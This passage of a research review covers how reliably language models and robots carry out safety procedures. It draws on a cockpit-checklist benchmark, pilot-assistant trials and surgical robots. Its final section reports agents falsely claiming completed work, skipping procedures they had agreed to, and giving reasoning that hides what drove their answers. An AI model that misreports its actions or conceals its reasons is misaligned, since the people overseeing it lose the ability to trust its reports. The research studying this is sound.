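Each model attempted every task three times, for 219 runs per model and 2,628 in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 72.6% of its runs both complete and safe. The benchmark measures repeatability with pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. The last column of the table shows what pass^3 would be if all tasks were equally hard for the model and its runs were independent.

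| Model | Safe and complete runs | Runs with no safety rule broken | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% | 15% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% | 10% |
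| deepseek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% | 1% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% | under 1% |

Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 (66.6%) met every critical goal but missed at least one other goal. Another 516 missed a critical goal. Only 20 met all the goals but broke a safety rule, because most runs that broke a rule also missed at least one goal and are counted in the first two groups.

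GPT-5.6 Sol's score depends heavily on the measure. It met 93.5% of the goals on average, even with runs that missed a critical goal counted as zero. In the same runs, it completed the whole procedure safely 72.6% of the time, and its rate for doing so three times in a row was 53.4%. The first figure is the least useful for a checklist, because an airline would probably not accept a crew that usually finished most of the items.

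Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max succeeded about equally often, but Gemini broke a safety rule in about one run in 200 and Qwen in about one in ten. Gemini mostly failed by omitting necessary actions. Whether that is worse than breaking a safety rule depends on the emergency, and a model can also avoid forbidden settings by doing very little. About 17% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to set a control had no useful effect, for example because the control was already in that position, compared with 5.5% of Gemini's.

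GLM-5.1 did better than its successor, GLM-5.2, and completed twice as many tasks in all three runs. Some older versions of Claude also beat newer ones on SOP-Bench.

### What three runs per task reveal

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded three times in a row on 39 of 73 tasks, a pass^3 of 53.4%. If it had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be 0.726³, or 38%. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, its pass^3 would be 72.6%. The measured result lies between the two, so the model's failures are partly concentrated in certain tasks.

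If each task *j* has its own success rate *pⱼ*, the expected pass^3 is the average of *pⱼ*³, which is never lower than the cube of the average rate. Suppose a model always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 45% of the time on the other half. Its average is 72.5% and its expected pass^3 is 55%, close to what GPT-5.6 Sol achieved. The true rates are surely more varied, but the example shows how far the average can be from a model's reliability on any one checklist.

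The 39 tasks account for 117 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 159 successful runs. On the other 34 tasks, it succeeded in 42 of 102 runs. None of these 34 tasks had more than two successes, so at least 21 of them had both a success and a failure. The model could therefore complete most of these tasks, but not consistently.

Qwen3.7 Max was more predictable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 37 tasks in all three runs, only two fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, although its overall success rate was almost 14 points lower. It failed at least 18 tasks in all three runs. An operator who could restrict each model to the checklists it completed every time would be able to use Qwen3.7 Max for nearly as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

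However, restricting it in this way would require many more runs. At 95% confidence, three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. To show with the same confidence that a model fails on a given checklist less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure. This is practical in a simulator, since GPT-5.6 Sol used about 54,000 tokens per run and 300 runs would take about 16 million. The result would hold only for that version of the model and for situations like the simulated ones.

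### Why the runs failed

To find out why runs failed, Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that return their reasoning as text (Qwen3.7 Max, deepseek-v4-pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B). They sorted the failures under six labels, and a run could have more than one.

| Label | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent execution | The model left out a step that it carried out in another run of the scenario, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, and gave no reason |
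| Reasoned deviation | The model gave a reason for doing something that conflicts with the handbook |
| Missing critical step | The model never carried out or mentioned a required step in any run of the scenario |
| Acting against feedback | The model read that a condition was unmet or a danger still present, and went ahead |
| Execution drift | The model listed a step and then skipped it, or claimed at the end to have done a step that it had not done |
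| Misreading | The model drew a conclusion that the instruments or instructions contradicted, for example about which engine had failed |

Inconsistent execution was the most common of the six labels and applied to 54.4% of the runs, followed by reasoned deviation at 39.1%. About a third of the runs came from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the weakest of the twelve models, and none came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the shares may differ for the leading models. The shares also depend on the reasons the models wrote down, which may not be what caused their actions.

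When a model left a step out of a failed run, the researchers also checked whether it had carried out that step in either of its other two runs of the same task. It had done so for 44% to 89% of missed steps, depending on the model, and for more than half in ten of the twelve models. The models could therefore carry out many of the steps they missed, but did not do so reliably.

The electrical fire task gave clear examples of other mistakes. In one run, the ELECTRICAL FIRE warning was still lit, and Qwen3.7 Max wrote that "this is likely a latched warning from the event". A latched warning stays on until somebody resets it, even after the danger has passed. Some real warnings work that way, but this one was lit because the fire was still burning. The researchers also describe a run in which the same model read the warning at turn 19 and ended the run at turn 20.

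The simulator makes this step easier by including an instrument that Cessna's handbook does not list. The instrument gave the model a direct reading of the hardest condition in the procedure, but the model explained the reading away.

In another run, while restoring electrical power, deepseek-v4-pro decided to leave the standby battery off because it "was part of the electrical fire procedure". Under Cessna's checklist, the pilot should arm the battery again once the fire is out and the flight needs power. In the run from the first section, the same model had made the opposite mistake and left the battery armed at the start. Both times its reason sounded sensible but came from general ideas about electrical systems instead of the checklist.

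### Wrong reasons that several models share

The 557 failed runs contained 1,580 unmet goals and broken rules. Yuan and colleagues divided these by whether the model had written a reason for what it did. The number without a reason fell steeply from the weaker models to the stronger ones. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had 526, Kimi K2.6 had 241, deepseek-v4-pro had 109 and Qwen3.7 Max had 114. The number with a reason varied much less, staying between 117 and 164 for all four.

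Some of the reasons also recurred across models. In the propeller overspeed scenario, one of the Piper's propellers turns faster than its limit. The handbook tells the pilot to reduce the throttle, set the propeller to its lowest speed, reduce airspeed, and then adjust the throttle to stay below 2,700 revolutions per minute, all with the engine still running. Three of the four models instead shut the engine down while the propeller was still above its speed limit, because they concluded that the governor, which regulates the propeller, had failed. In one such run, deepseek-v4-pro saw 2,710 revolutions per minute, wrote, "The governor isn't controlling it," and shut down an engine that the pilot could have kept running.

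In another example, the Piper's engine fire procedure requires open cowl flaps, the small doors that let cooling air through the engine compartment. Some models closed them to starve the fire of oxygen, as many people would if they knew about fires but not about this aircraft.

Cases in which at least three models gave the same kind of wrong reason were concentrated in four scenarios, which contained 20 tasks in total. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of all twelve models and found that models scoring ten points higher overall scored, on average, 3.8 points higher on these 20 tasks and 12.3 points higher on the other 53.

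Part of that contrast is arithmetic, because the overall score averages both groups, so if one improves slowly the other must improve faster than average. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues also chose 20 comparison tasks on which the four weakest models did as badly as on the tasks with shared wrong reasons, succeeding about 5% of the time. Models gained 14.2 points on the comparison tasks for every ten points of overall success, far more than on the tasks with shared wrong reasons.

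The selection could still exaggerate the effect, because the researchers picked the 20 tasks by looking at the failures of four of the models on the graph. GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of the four, so its result is more convincing. It succeeded in 40% of its runs on these tasks and 80% on the comparison tasks. The 20 tasks make up about a quarter of the benchmark but account for 36 of the model's 60 failures. It succeeded in 85% of its runs on all the other tasks.

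A likely explanation is that the two kinds of mistake have different causes. Leaving out a step is an accidental error, which more capable models make less often. Closing the cowl flaps follows from a rule that is right for most fires, and a model's general training may never correct it, because the exception appears in the handbook for one aircraft. A more capable model may apply the rule more consistently, even on the aircraft where it is wrong.

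Shared beliefs also make voting among several models a weaker safeguard. Voting looked promising in the puzzle experiments because different models tended to get different steps wrong, and it would help with forgotten steps. But it would not have corrected the error on the propeller overspeed, where three of the four models would have voted to shut down the engine.

### The models had no handbook

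The benchmark's main limit is that the models had to recall every procedure, as in the electrical fire run in the first section, because the lookup tools did not cover checklists. The 72.6% therefore does not measure how often a model succeeds when it has a handbook to follow.

Cessna's and Piper's handbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but nobody outside the companies that built the models can check. General knowledge of aviation was a poor predictor of success in the cockpit. Yuan and colleagues gave six of the models 1,200 multiple-choice questions drawn from flight manuals and regulations. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B got 86.3% right and deepseek-v4-pro got 85.9%, but Qwen succeeded in only 18.7% of its cockpit runs and deepseek in 46.1%, so an operator could not have picked the better one from their exam scores.

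Supplying the text would probably prevent some failures more than others. A model that has never learned that the cowl flaps should be open could read it there. It might also forget fewer steps, although models in the office tests left out required checks even when they were given the full procedure. The text would help less with a model that misreads a fire warning as left over from earlier. Cessna's list already tells the pilot to make sure the fire is out, and doing so depends on interpreting the warning correctly.

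The simulator also leaves out much of what makes an emergency difficult, including faulty sensors, faults that develop unpredictably, and time limits. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51 tool calls per run, and in an emergency as short as US Airways 1549's, a model's speed would matter as much as its accuracy.

### Assistants that look up the procedure

Other researchers have built cockpit assistants that do retrieve the text, but they measured different things. *Virtual Co-Pilot* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024), written when language models were much weaker, proposed an assistant for airliners with a single pilot. The assistant combined the pilot's request with instrument readings and searched the manuals for the procedure that applied. In a preliminary case study, it analysed the situation correctly 90.5% of the time and retrieved the procedure information effectively 86.5% of the time.

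These figures measure how often the system found the right text. Even if a crew or another program then carried out every retrieved procedure perfectly, about one emergency in seven would still go wrong because the search failed. Retrieval therefore needs its own test and standard.

The assistant that Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeRAAT* ran in a commercial flight simulator with a detailed model of the Airbus A320neo. It works as follows:

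1. Software splits the aircraft's manuals into short, overlapping passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. When the aircraft issues a warning or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the alert messages, the flight data, the weather and the nearby airports.
3. It retrieves the ten passages that best match the situation.
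4. The model, GPT-4o, receives all of this with an instruction to be concise, and its advice appears in a window in the cockpit.

Three professional pilots flew two scenarios with the assistant. In the first, fuel was draining unevenly from the wing tanks, and the assistant identified a possible leak and ranked airports for a diversion. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in bad weather. The assistant advised the pilot to land, because staying in the air would give other systems time to fail.

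All three pilots valued the comparison of airports most, and one who flies the A320 said other systems lack it. They wanted to speak to the assistant instead of typing. Pilots who followed its advice resolved the situation sooner, though Schlichting and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily a measure of success. The study had three pilots and didn't score individual steps, so it can't show whether the advice matched Airbus's procedures line by line.

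The design also has two weaknesses for checklists. A search for the ten best passages could return half of a procedure, or parts of two similar ones, such as Cessna's lists for electrical and cabin fires. The model then rewrites the retrieved text, and telling it to be concise is risky because every line of a checklist has a purpose. An assistant that found the page and displayed the approved text unchanged, as Boeing's electronic checklist does, would avoid the second problem.

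People did the steps themselves in both systems and in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), which guided pilots through a preflight checklist in virtual reality. They also did the steps with a later assistant, which Stanford University (2026) reported had flown in a Learjet 25. In this evidence, models have either operated the controls or searched the handbook, but not both.

No published test appears to have combined the two yet. The Beihang cockpit would make this fairly easy, since researchers could rerun the same 73 tasks with the correct page in the prompt. A second version could supply the whole handbook and make the model find the page, and the difference in scores would show how much having to search affects performance. If GPT-5.6 Sol still closed the cowl flaps with the word "open" in its prompt, the failure would be in following the procedure rather than remembering it.

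## Trials with pilots, aircraft and robots

Giving a model the manual does not guarantee advice that fits the aircraft. In a flight-simulator experiment at MIT, a chatbot that could search the right handbook still recommended the flap setting that suits most training aircraft, which was wrong for the one the pilots were flying. Trials with real people or machines can reveal problems that a benchmark cannot detect, but they tend to be small, and few cockpit trials have scored the steps of a procedure.

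### A chatbot and a sparing assistant

Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, in *A Pilot Study* (2025), recruited 23 pilots to fly a simulated single-engine Beech G36 out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. They loaded the aircraft to its maximum weight and set the temperature to 39°C, which thins the air and leaves the aircraft little spare performance. The pilots had the aircraft's handbook and unlimited time to plan. They knew they would be testing one of two assistants, but not which one the researchers had built.

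Eleven pilots had a chatbot based on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. It could search the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos and airport data, and it answered only when a pilot typed or spoke a question. The other pilots had LISA, the researchers' own assistant, which compares the state of the flight with past accidents and near-accidents. It gives short spoken alerts without being asked, such as a warning about a runway, a reminder to set the flaps, or a notice that the airspeed is getting low. LISA combines hand-written rules with machine learning, but Arnold and colleagues do not say which method produces which alerts.

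In the first scenario, the engine had lost part of its power. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute, when a healthy engine shows at least 2,650 on takeoff. The right response was to stay on the ground. Every pilot using the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of those using LISA avoided the accident.

In the second scenario the engine worked, but the aircraft stood at the start of the more dangerous runway, which the wind appeared to favour. The pilot also had to learn from a 419-page handbook that the flaps should be up. Each pilot had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36% of those with the chatbot.

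Nine of the eleven pilots with the chatbot had stopped using it by then, some frustrated by its long answers. The other two asked about flaps. The chatbot told them, in effect, that lowering the flaps slightly would help, and both crashed. The answer confirmed a belief that many pilots bring from training aircraft, so it removed a doubt that might have led them to check the handbook again. The language models in the Beihang cockpit made the same kind of mistake when they closed the cowl flaps, but they had no handbook to search.

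The crashes alone are weak evidence that the chatbot made matters worse. Seven of the eleven pilots failed the second scenario, so even if the chatbot had no effect, there was a 21/55, or 38%, chance that both of its users would be among them. The chatbot's advice to lower the flaps is stronger evidence, because doing so reduced the aircraft's performance when it had none to spare.

LISA's advantage is too large to put down to luck. In the second scenario, an exact test gives a probability below 1 in 200 of a gap that wide if the assistants were equally good. The cause is less clear. Unlike the chatbot, LISA spoke first, kept its messages short and drew on accident records, and the researchers had modelled the scenarios on real accidents. Most of the chatbot's users had given up on it, so the second scenario mainly compared LISA with no help. An ordinary warning that compared engine speed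 with a minimum, with no learned component, could also have caught the fault in the first scenario.

Arnold and colleagues also left out pilots who declined to fly, although they describe refusing as a natural and safe choice. They scored whether a pilot rejected the takeoff or cleared the terrain, but not whether the pilot completed a checklist, so a pilot could skip half the preflight items and still pass by reaching 14,500 feet.

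### The Learjet trial

In a larger trial, Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School had 24 pilots fly a Learjet 25 through two specially designed scenarios, with and without an assistant that ran on an iPad. FlightGlobal describes the pilots as student test pilots. The assistant searched checklists and manuals and returned guidance within seconds. The team kept the rarest and most dangerous failures for a moving simulator on the ground.

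Having each pilot fly both with and without the assistant is a better design than comparing two groups, because each pilot's skill then affects both results equally. But a pilot cannot be surprised by the same fault twice, so the two flights need different faults. The researchers then need to make the scenarios equally hard, or vary which one each pilot flies with the assistant.

They set out to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed failures that were hard to interpret. In January 2026 they were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper. They do not appear to have published the results since, so the trial does not yet show whether the assistant helped.

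Given the MIT experiment, one result to look for in that paper is how often the assistant was wrong and how often the pilot acted on its answer anyway. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a member of the test team, said the flights had taught him what information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure, so the team may have the observations it needs. Expert pilots who were shown LeRAAT, an earlier assistant from Schlichting and colleagues, wanted it to have more data on runway directions and on official notices about changes at airports. Missing information of this kind matters because a wrong belief about the runway was part of the trap at Telluride.

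Other groups have tested assistants in flight but published even less evidence of what they achieved. *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes four flights in May 2025 by four test pilots in a Pipistrel Panthera, a four-seat light aircraft. The pilots acted out drowsiness, incapacitation and a passenger's illness. The system, from the European project DARWIN, responded by offering to take over tasks, suggesting a diversion or starting an automatic landing. DLR calls the trials successful but gives no count of the system's correct and incorrect actions.

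In August and September 2026, a portable assistant called Murdock flew on three US Air Force tanker aircraft. Murdock's maker, Beacon AI, reported five flights and 20 hours in three weeks, according to Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026). Murdock reads the aircraft's data and informs the crew but controls nothing. The company's statement shows that the equipment worked alongside operational crews, but it does not include a figure for how often Murdock's information was right.

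### When software carries out the checklist beside a pilot

Researchers at Cranfield University had software carry out an emergency checklist while a pilot watched (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026, *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*). They simulated an Airbus A330 in cruise with the other pilot incapacitated. When the left engine's oil overheated, the software began the engine shutdown checklist. It waited a few seconds before each action, displayed a countdown that the pilot could interrupt, and turned each completed line green.

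This assistant was a hand-written script that moved the simulated controls in a fixed sequence. Despite the title, no part of it was learned. The trial is still useful here because any difficulty the pilots had with the script would probably remain if a language model replaced it.

Two of the four pilots flew six scenarios each and the other two flew eight, for a total of 28 runs. Some runs began with the pilot in the seat, and others with the pilot returning to find the software already working. The researchers varied whether the assistant communicated by display, voice or moving the throttle levers, and interviewed the pilots afterwards.

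Watching the assistant, which was meant to save work, took up much of the attention the pilots needed for flying. One said he could no longer do the job of the pilot flying because he was reading the display and trying to work out what the computer was doing. He also disliked having to finish a checklist that the software had begun. "I'm picking up half a drill now because half a drill is done," he told the interviewers. In an ordinary crew, the pilot monitoring calls out each action and the other pilot confirms the critical switches, but the script replaced that conversation with only a timer.

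A more serious problem was that the assistant did not set the remaining engine to its maximum continuous thrust, which the crew needs to do before shutting down the other engine in cruise. The aircraft began to drift down from its assigned altitude before the pilot had arranged a descent with air traffic control, yet every line on the display could still turn green. Pilots who advised on the design had asked for the software to handle only checklist actions and leave higher-level decisions to the human, so the thrust setting may have been assigned to neither.

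The pilots also questioned the hurry, since they had plenty of altitude. Several would have put the descent and the radio call before the checklist, and one said that as captain he might prefer to leave the engine running. Another pointed out that a longer delay before each action would keep the pilot watching the timer for longer, so it would not necessarily help. Saunders and colleagues did not publish timings or error counts, so it is unclear how common these problems are.

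### Robotic co-pilots and Merlin's flights

Some projects aim to build a machine that can take a pilot's place in a cockpit designed for people. In ALIAS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, Aurora Flight Sciences put a robotic arm in the co-pilot's position, and in 2017 the arm landed a simulated Boeing 737. Another contractor, Sikorsky, flew a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody aboard in 2022. Engineers supplied the procedures for each aircraft in advance, including the order of the steps. Machine learning played at most a supporting role, in tasks such as recognising speech.

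PIBOT makes greater use of a learned system. This humanoid robot from KAIST, a South Korean university, sits in the pilot's seat and works the ordinary controls with its arms. A language model processes the aircraft's manuals and emergency procedures to determine the next step, while separate control software moves the arms. KAIST has demonstrated the robot in a flight simulator. PIBOT comes closer than the other projects to a system that can read a new checklist and carry it out, but a demonstration does not establish how often the robot completes one.

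Merlin Labs, an American startup, installs its equipment in existing aircraft. A reporter who is also a pilot flew in its Cessna Caravan for CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026). A language-processing model listened to instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered over the radio in a synthetic voice. The aircraft turned to the new course only after the test pilot said "Authorize". The system later flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind.

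The only learned part CNN describes is the one that handles speech. CNN does not explain how much of the flight control is learned, and conventional autopilots have long been able to hold a course and fly an approach. The pilot's authorisation is a useful safeguard because the system does not act on an instruction until the pilot approves it. A misheard heading does no harm if the pilot notices it, but a pilot who has correctly said "Authorize" hundreds of times may stop listening closely.

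Merlin told CNN that it had completed hundreds of test flights and was working towards certification. That is far more flying than in any of the other cockpit trials, but outsiders cannot judge the system's reliability from the number of flights alone. They would also need to know how many instructions it received, how many it misunderstood, and how often the pilot refused to authorise an action or took over. Merlin's chief executive said the company wants to put AI alongside human pilots, and that fully pilotless passenger flights are still far away.

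### A robot that operated on gallbladders

Surgery is a clearer test of whether a learned system can carry out the steps of a physical procedure in order. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot at Johns Hopkins University to do part of a gallbladder removal. In a sequence of 17 tasks, the robot had to hold the gallbladder, clip the duct and the artery that connect it to the body, and cut between the clips. The order matters because cutting before the clips are in place would let bile or blood escape.

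The system has two learned parts, one above the other:

1. The upper part looks at the camera images and writes an instruction in plain language for the next task.
2. The lower part turns that instruction and the images into movements of the robot's arms.
3. If a movement goes wrong, the upper part can issue a corrective instruction instead of the next task, and the lower part tries again.

The training material was video of people operating on dead pigs. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports that there were 17 hours of it, with captions describing each task. The captions provided the upper part with examples of when to give each instruction.

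Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders outside a living body, none of which had been used in its training. The robot completed the procedure on all eight without human help. Electronics360 reports that it was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results.

The robot could retry a missed grip but not a misplaced cut, so its 100% success rate also depended on which steps the errors happened to occur in. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Kim and colleagues claim autonomy at the level of a surgical step, which is an appropriately narrow claim.

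### Losing the place in a live operation

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) in Seoul attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a two-armed robot on the recordings, then let it operate on four other live rabbits with an electrically heated cutting instrument.

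The robot completed three of the four operations. In each of those, it went from the first approach to the cut in 15 to 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth, before the learned policy had done anything, conventional safety software stopped an arm that had started in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished by hand. The policy succeeded in all three operations it began, but anyone who wants to rely on such a robot needs the success rate of the whole system, which was three out of four. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

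In the live operations, the surgeon selected each phase of the procedure for the robot with a keypress. The four phases were approaching the appendix, lifting it, bringing up the cutting instrument and cutting. The robot's policy used input from only the last fifth of a second, which is too short to identify the phase, so the researchers had trained a separate network to recognise it from video. They did not rely on that network in the live operations because, in earlier tests on a dead rabbit, it had typically jumped to the last phase within about 11 seconds. It still ran in the background, and its output matched the surgeon's selection on only 24.6% of the control steps.

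Yee and colleagues had used a simulator to measure how identifying the wrong phase affects the robot. When the simulator supplied the true phase, the robot lifted the appendix and closed the cutting instrument on it safely in 81% of 16 attempts. With the same policy controlling its movements, but the phase supplied by the network trained on surgical video, it did so in 25%. A Boeing 777's checklist can use sensors to track which steps are complete, but no sensor in a rabbit's abdomen detects when the lift is complete. The network used to detect this from video failed when the camera images differed from those in its training.

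Hand-written rules also protected the cutting current. The robot could switch it on only if the policy's signal passed a threshold twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock allowed it. In the logs, the jaws were closed in all 108 samples taken while the policy was applying current.

The same experiments show that testing a model on recorded steps can miss unsafe behavior. Yee and colleagues compared versions of the policy by how closely each one predicted the surgeon's recorded movements. As they let training change more of the network that processes the images, the average prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But in the simulator, where the policy had to respond to the results of its own movements, the share of attempts in which the robot pushed an instrument dangerously far from its entry point rose from 6% to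 69%.

### What trials of this size can show

The two surgical experiments scored progress through the procedure, which the cockpit trials did not report.

| Trial | Size | What the researchers or company reported | Were procedural steps scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, two assistants | 23 pilots, simulator | Takeoff rejected or terrain cleared | No |
| Stanford University, Learjet | 24 pilots, aircraft | Results not yet published | No step measure announced |
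| DLR, DARWIN | 4 flights | Successful completion | No |
| Anews, Murdock | 5 flights | Hours flown | No |
| Saunders and colleagues, scripted checklist | 4 pilots, 28 simulator runs | Interviews | No |
| CNN, Merlin | Hundreds of flights, by the company's count | One flight described | No |
| Kim and colleagues, gallbladders | 8 organs | Completion without help | Yes, as a full sequence |
| Yee and colleagues, appendix removal | 4 live rabbits | Completion and safety limits | Yes, by stage |

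A single success proves that something is possible, and these surgical trials make it hard to doubt that a learned policy can complete a delicate sequence on tissue it has never seen. Small trials are also good at finding common problems. A problem that affects a tenth of runs has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 24 independent runs, while one that affects a thousandth has about a 2% chance. The invented flap advice, the half-finished checklist and the network that lost its place all appeared within a few dozen runs, which suggests that such problems are not rare under those conditions.

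Supervision can make a system look more reliable than it is. A test pilot or surgeon who steps in early may prevent a failure that the trial would have recorded, so a run without an accident may reflect the supervisor's skill more than the machine's. Researchers can account for this by logging every takeover and what the system was about to do. Companies that announce a trial have less reason to publish such a log, and without one, even an accurate announcement is weak evidence.

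Aviation researchers could score the steps without much new equipment. In the runs without automation, the Cranfield script already monitored the simulated controls to detect whether the pilot had completed each action. A trial with more pilots could use the same readings to count omissions, wrong settings and steps out of order, with and without an assistant.

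## Whether a model's account of its own steps can serve as proof

The easiest record of a run to obtain is the system's own report. A model working through the Cessna fire checklist could read out each line, act on it and state that the step is done, as an airline crew does. The transcript would look like a full account of the procedure and would not require installing a sensor.

### Why the words and the action can differ

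In an agent, the same model writes both the command to move a switch and the sentence reporting that the switch was moved. The command and its result usually appear earlier in the text the model is continuing, which makes a true report likely. But the model can write the sentence without ever having issued the command. Unlike a sensed item on a Boeing 777 checklist, the sentence has no link to the switch's position.

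A report is therefore only as strong as its absence when the step was skipped. Suppose a model does a step with probability *q*, always reports it when it has done it, and also reports it in a share *f* of the runs in which it has not. Then

P(done | reported) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

Suppose a model does a step 90% of the time and always reports the step when it does it. If it also reports the step as done 80% of the times it skips it, its report raises the probability that the step was done from 90% to only 92%. If that false-report rate is 1%, the same report raises the probability to 99.9%.

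*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives a reason to expect a high *f*. Raters who score a model's text during training may not see what the model did. If they don't, two models that write the same report earn the same reward, even if only one did the work. The argument is weaker for models whose training also checked results, for example by running the code they wrote.

Self-reports differ in what they describe, and so in what could show them to be false.

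| Self-report | Example in the electrical fire | What it would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of completion | The model's final message lists the standby battery as off | The switch movements |
| Reasoning text written before acting | The model works out whether the fire warning is still valid, then opens the vents | The process that led to the choice |
| Stated reason | The model tells the pilot that it left a breaker alone because it may mark the source of the fire | Whatever made it leave the breaker alone |

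### Claims of completion

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, such as the code for a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context, every tool worked, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the tool results.

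By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs they claimed a full review, in 27.5% they did not mention the gap, and in the rest they admitted it. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409, so the claim was true less than half the time even if they made it in every complete run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the Beihang cockpit, left files unopened in 59 of its 100 runs and admitted it in three of those.

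Runs that falsely claimed a full review also missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file.

These rates should not be applied to a 14-step checklist. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But it can also occur in shorter tasks, as in the cockpit benchmark, where some models claimed to have completed steps they had skipped.

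*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer service agents' closing messages with the final state of the database. Of 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended with a false claim of success, such as a statement that the agent had issued a refund. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Its working text tended to contain arguments that the action should have succeeded rather than checks of whether it had.

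A model's promise to follow a procedure is no better as proof than its claim to have followed it. Shin asked agents to open 50 files one at a time. Without further emphasis, six models from 2024 and 2025 did not do so in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the method in all ten of its sessions and then read the files in a batch every time. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, Claude complied every time, but GPT-4o still never did. The wording of an instruction can change what a model does, but a reader cannot tell from the model's agreement alone whether it followed the procedure.

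### Planting a reason to see whether the model mentions it

A log can show that a model did not complete a step it claimed to complete, but it does not record the model's reasons. To test whether a model reports its reasons faithfully, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

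Anthropic's version of this experiment, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), used six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer obtained without authorisation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

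Both models are now old, and the percentages depend heavily on the test. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public and found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1. He attributes the difference between his figure and Anthropic's 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of what counts as mentioning a hint.

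Across all 12 models, Young found an average faithfulness rate of 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different method of scoring the same answers raised the average to 82.6% and one model's rate from 68% to 99%. The newer work suggests that reasoning text is more faithful than Anthropic's figures implied, but it does not give a rate that an airline could use in a safety case. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 paper, also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints, though less of it in reasoning models.

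How often models mentioned a hint also depended on its type. They mentioned it in 79% of cases when it was an answer obtained without authorisation, but in only 36% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. This could matter on a checklist, because a model that has wrongly announced a step as done could later repeat that answer for consistency without saying so.

The reasons a model gives its user appear to be worse evidence than its reasoning text. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A pilot who reads only the answer could see a sensible justification that leaves out what changed the model's choice.

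### Reasoning text on simple steps

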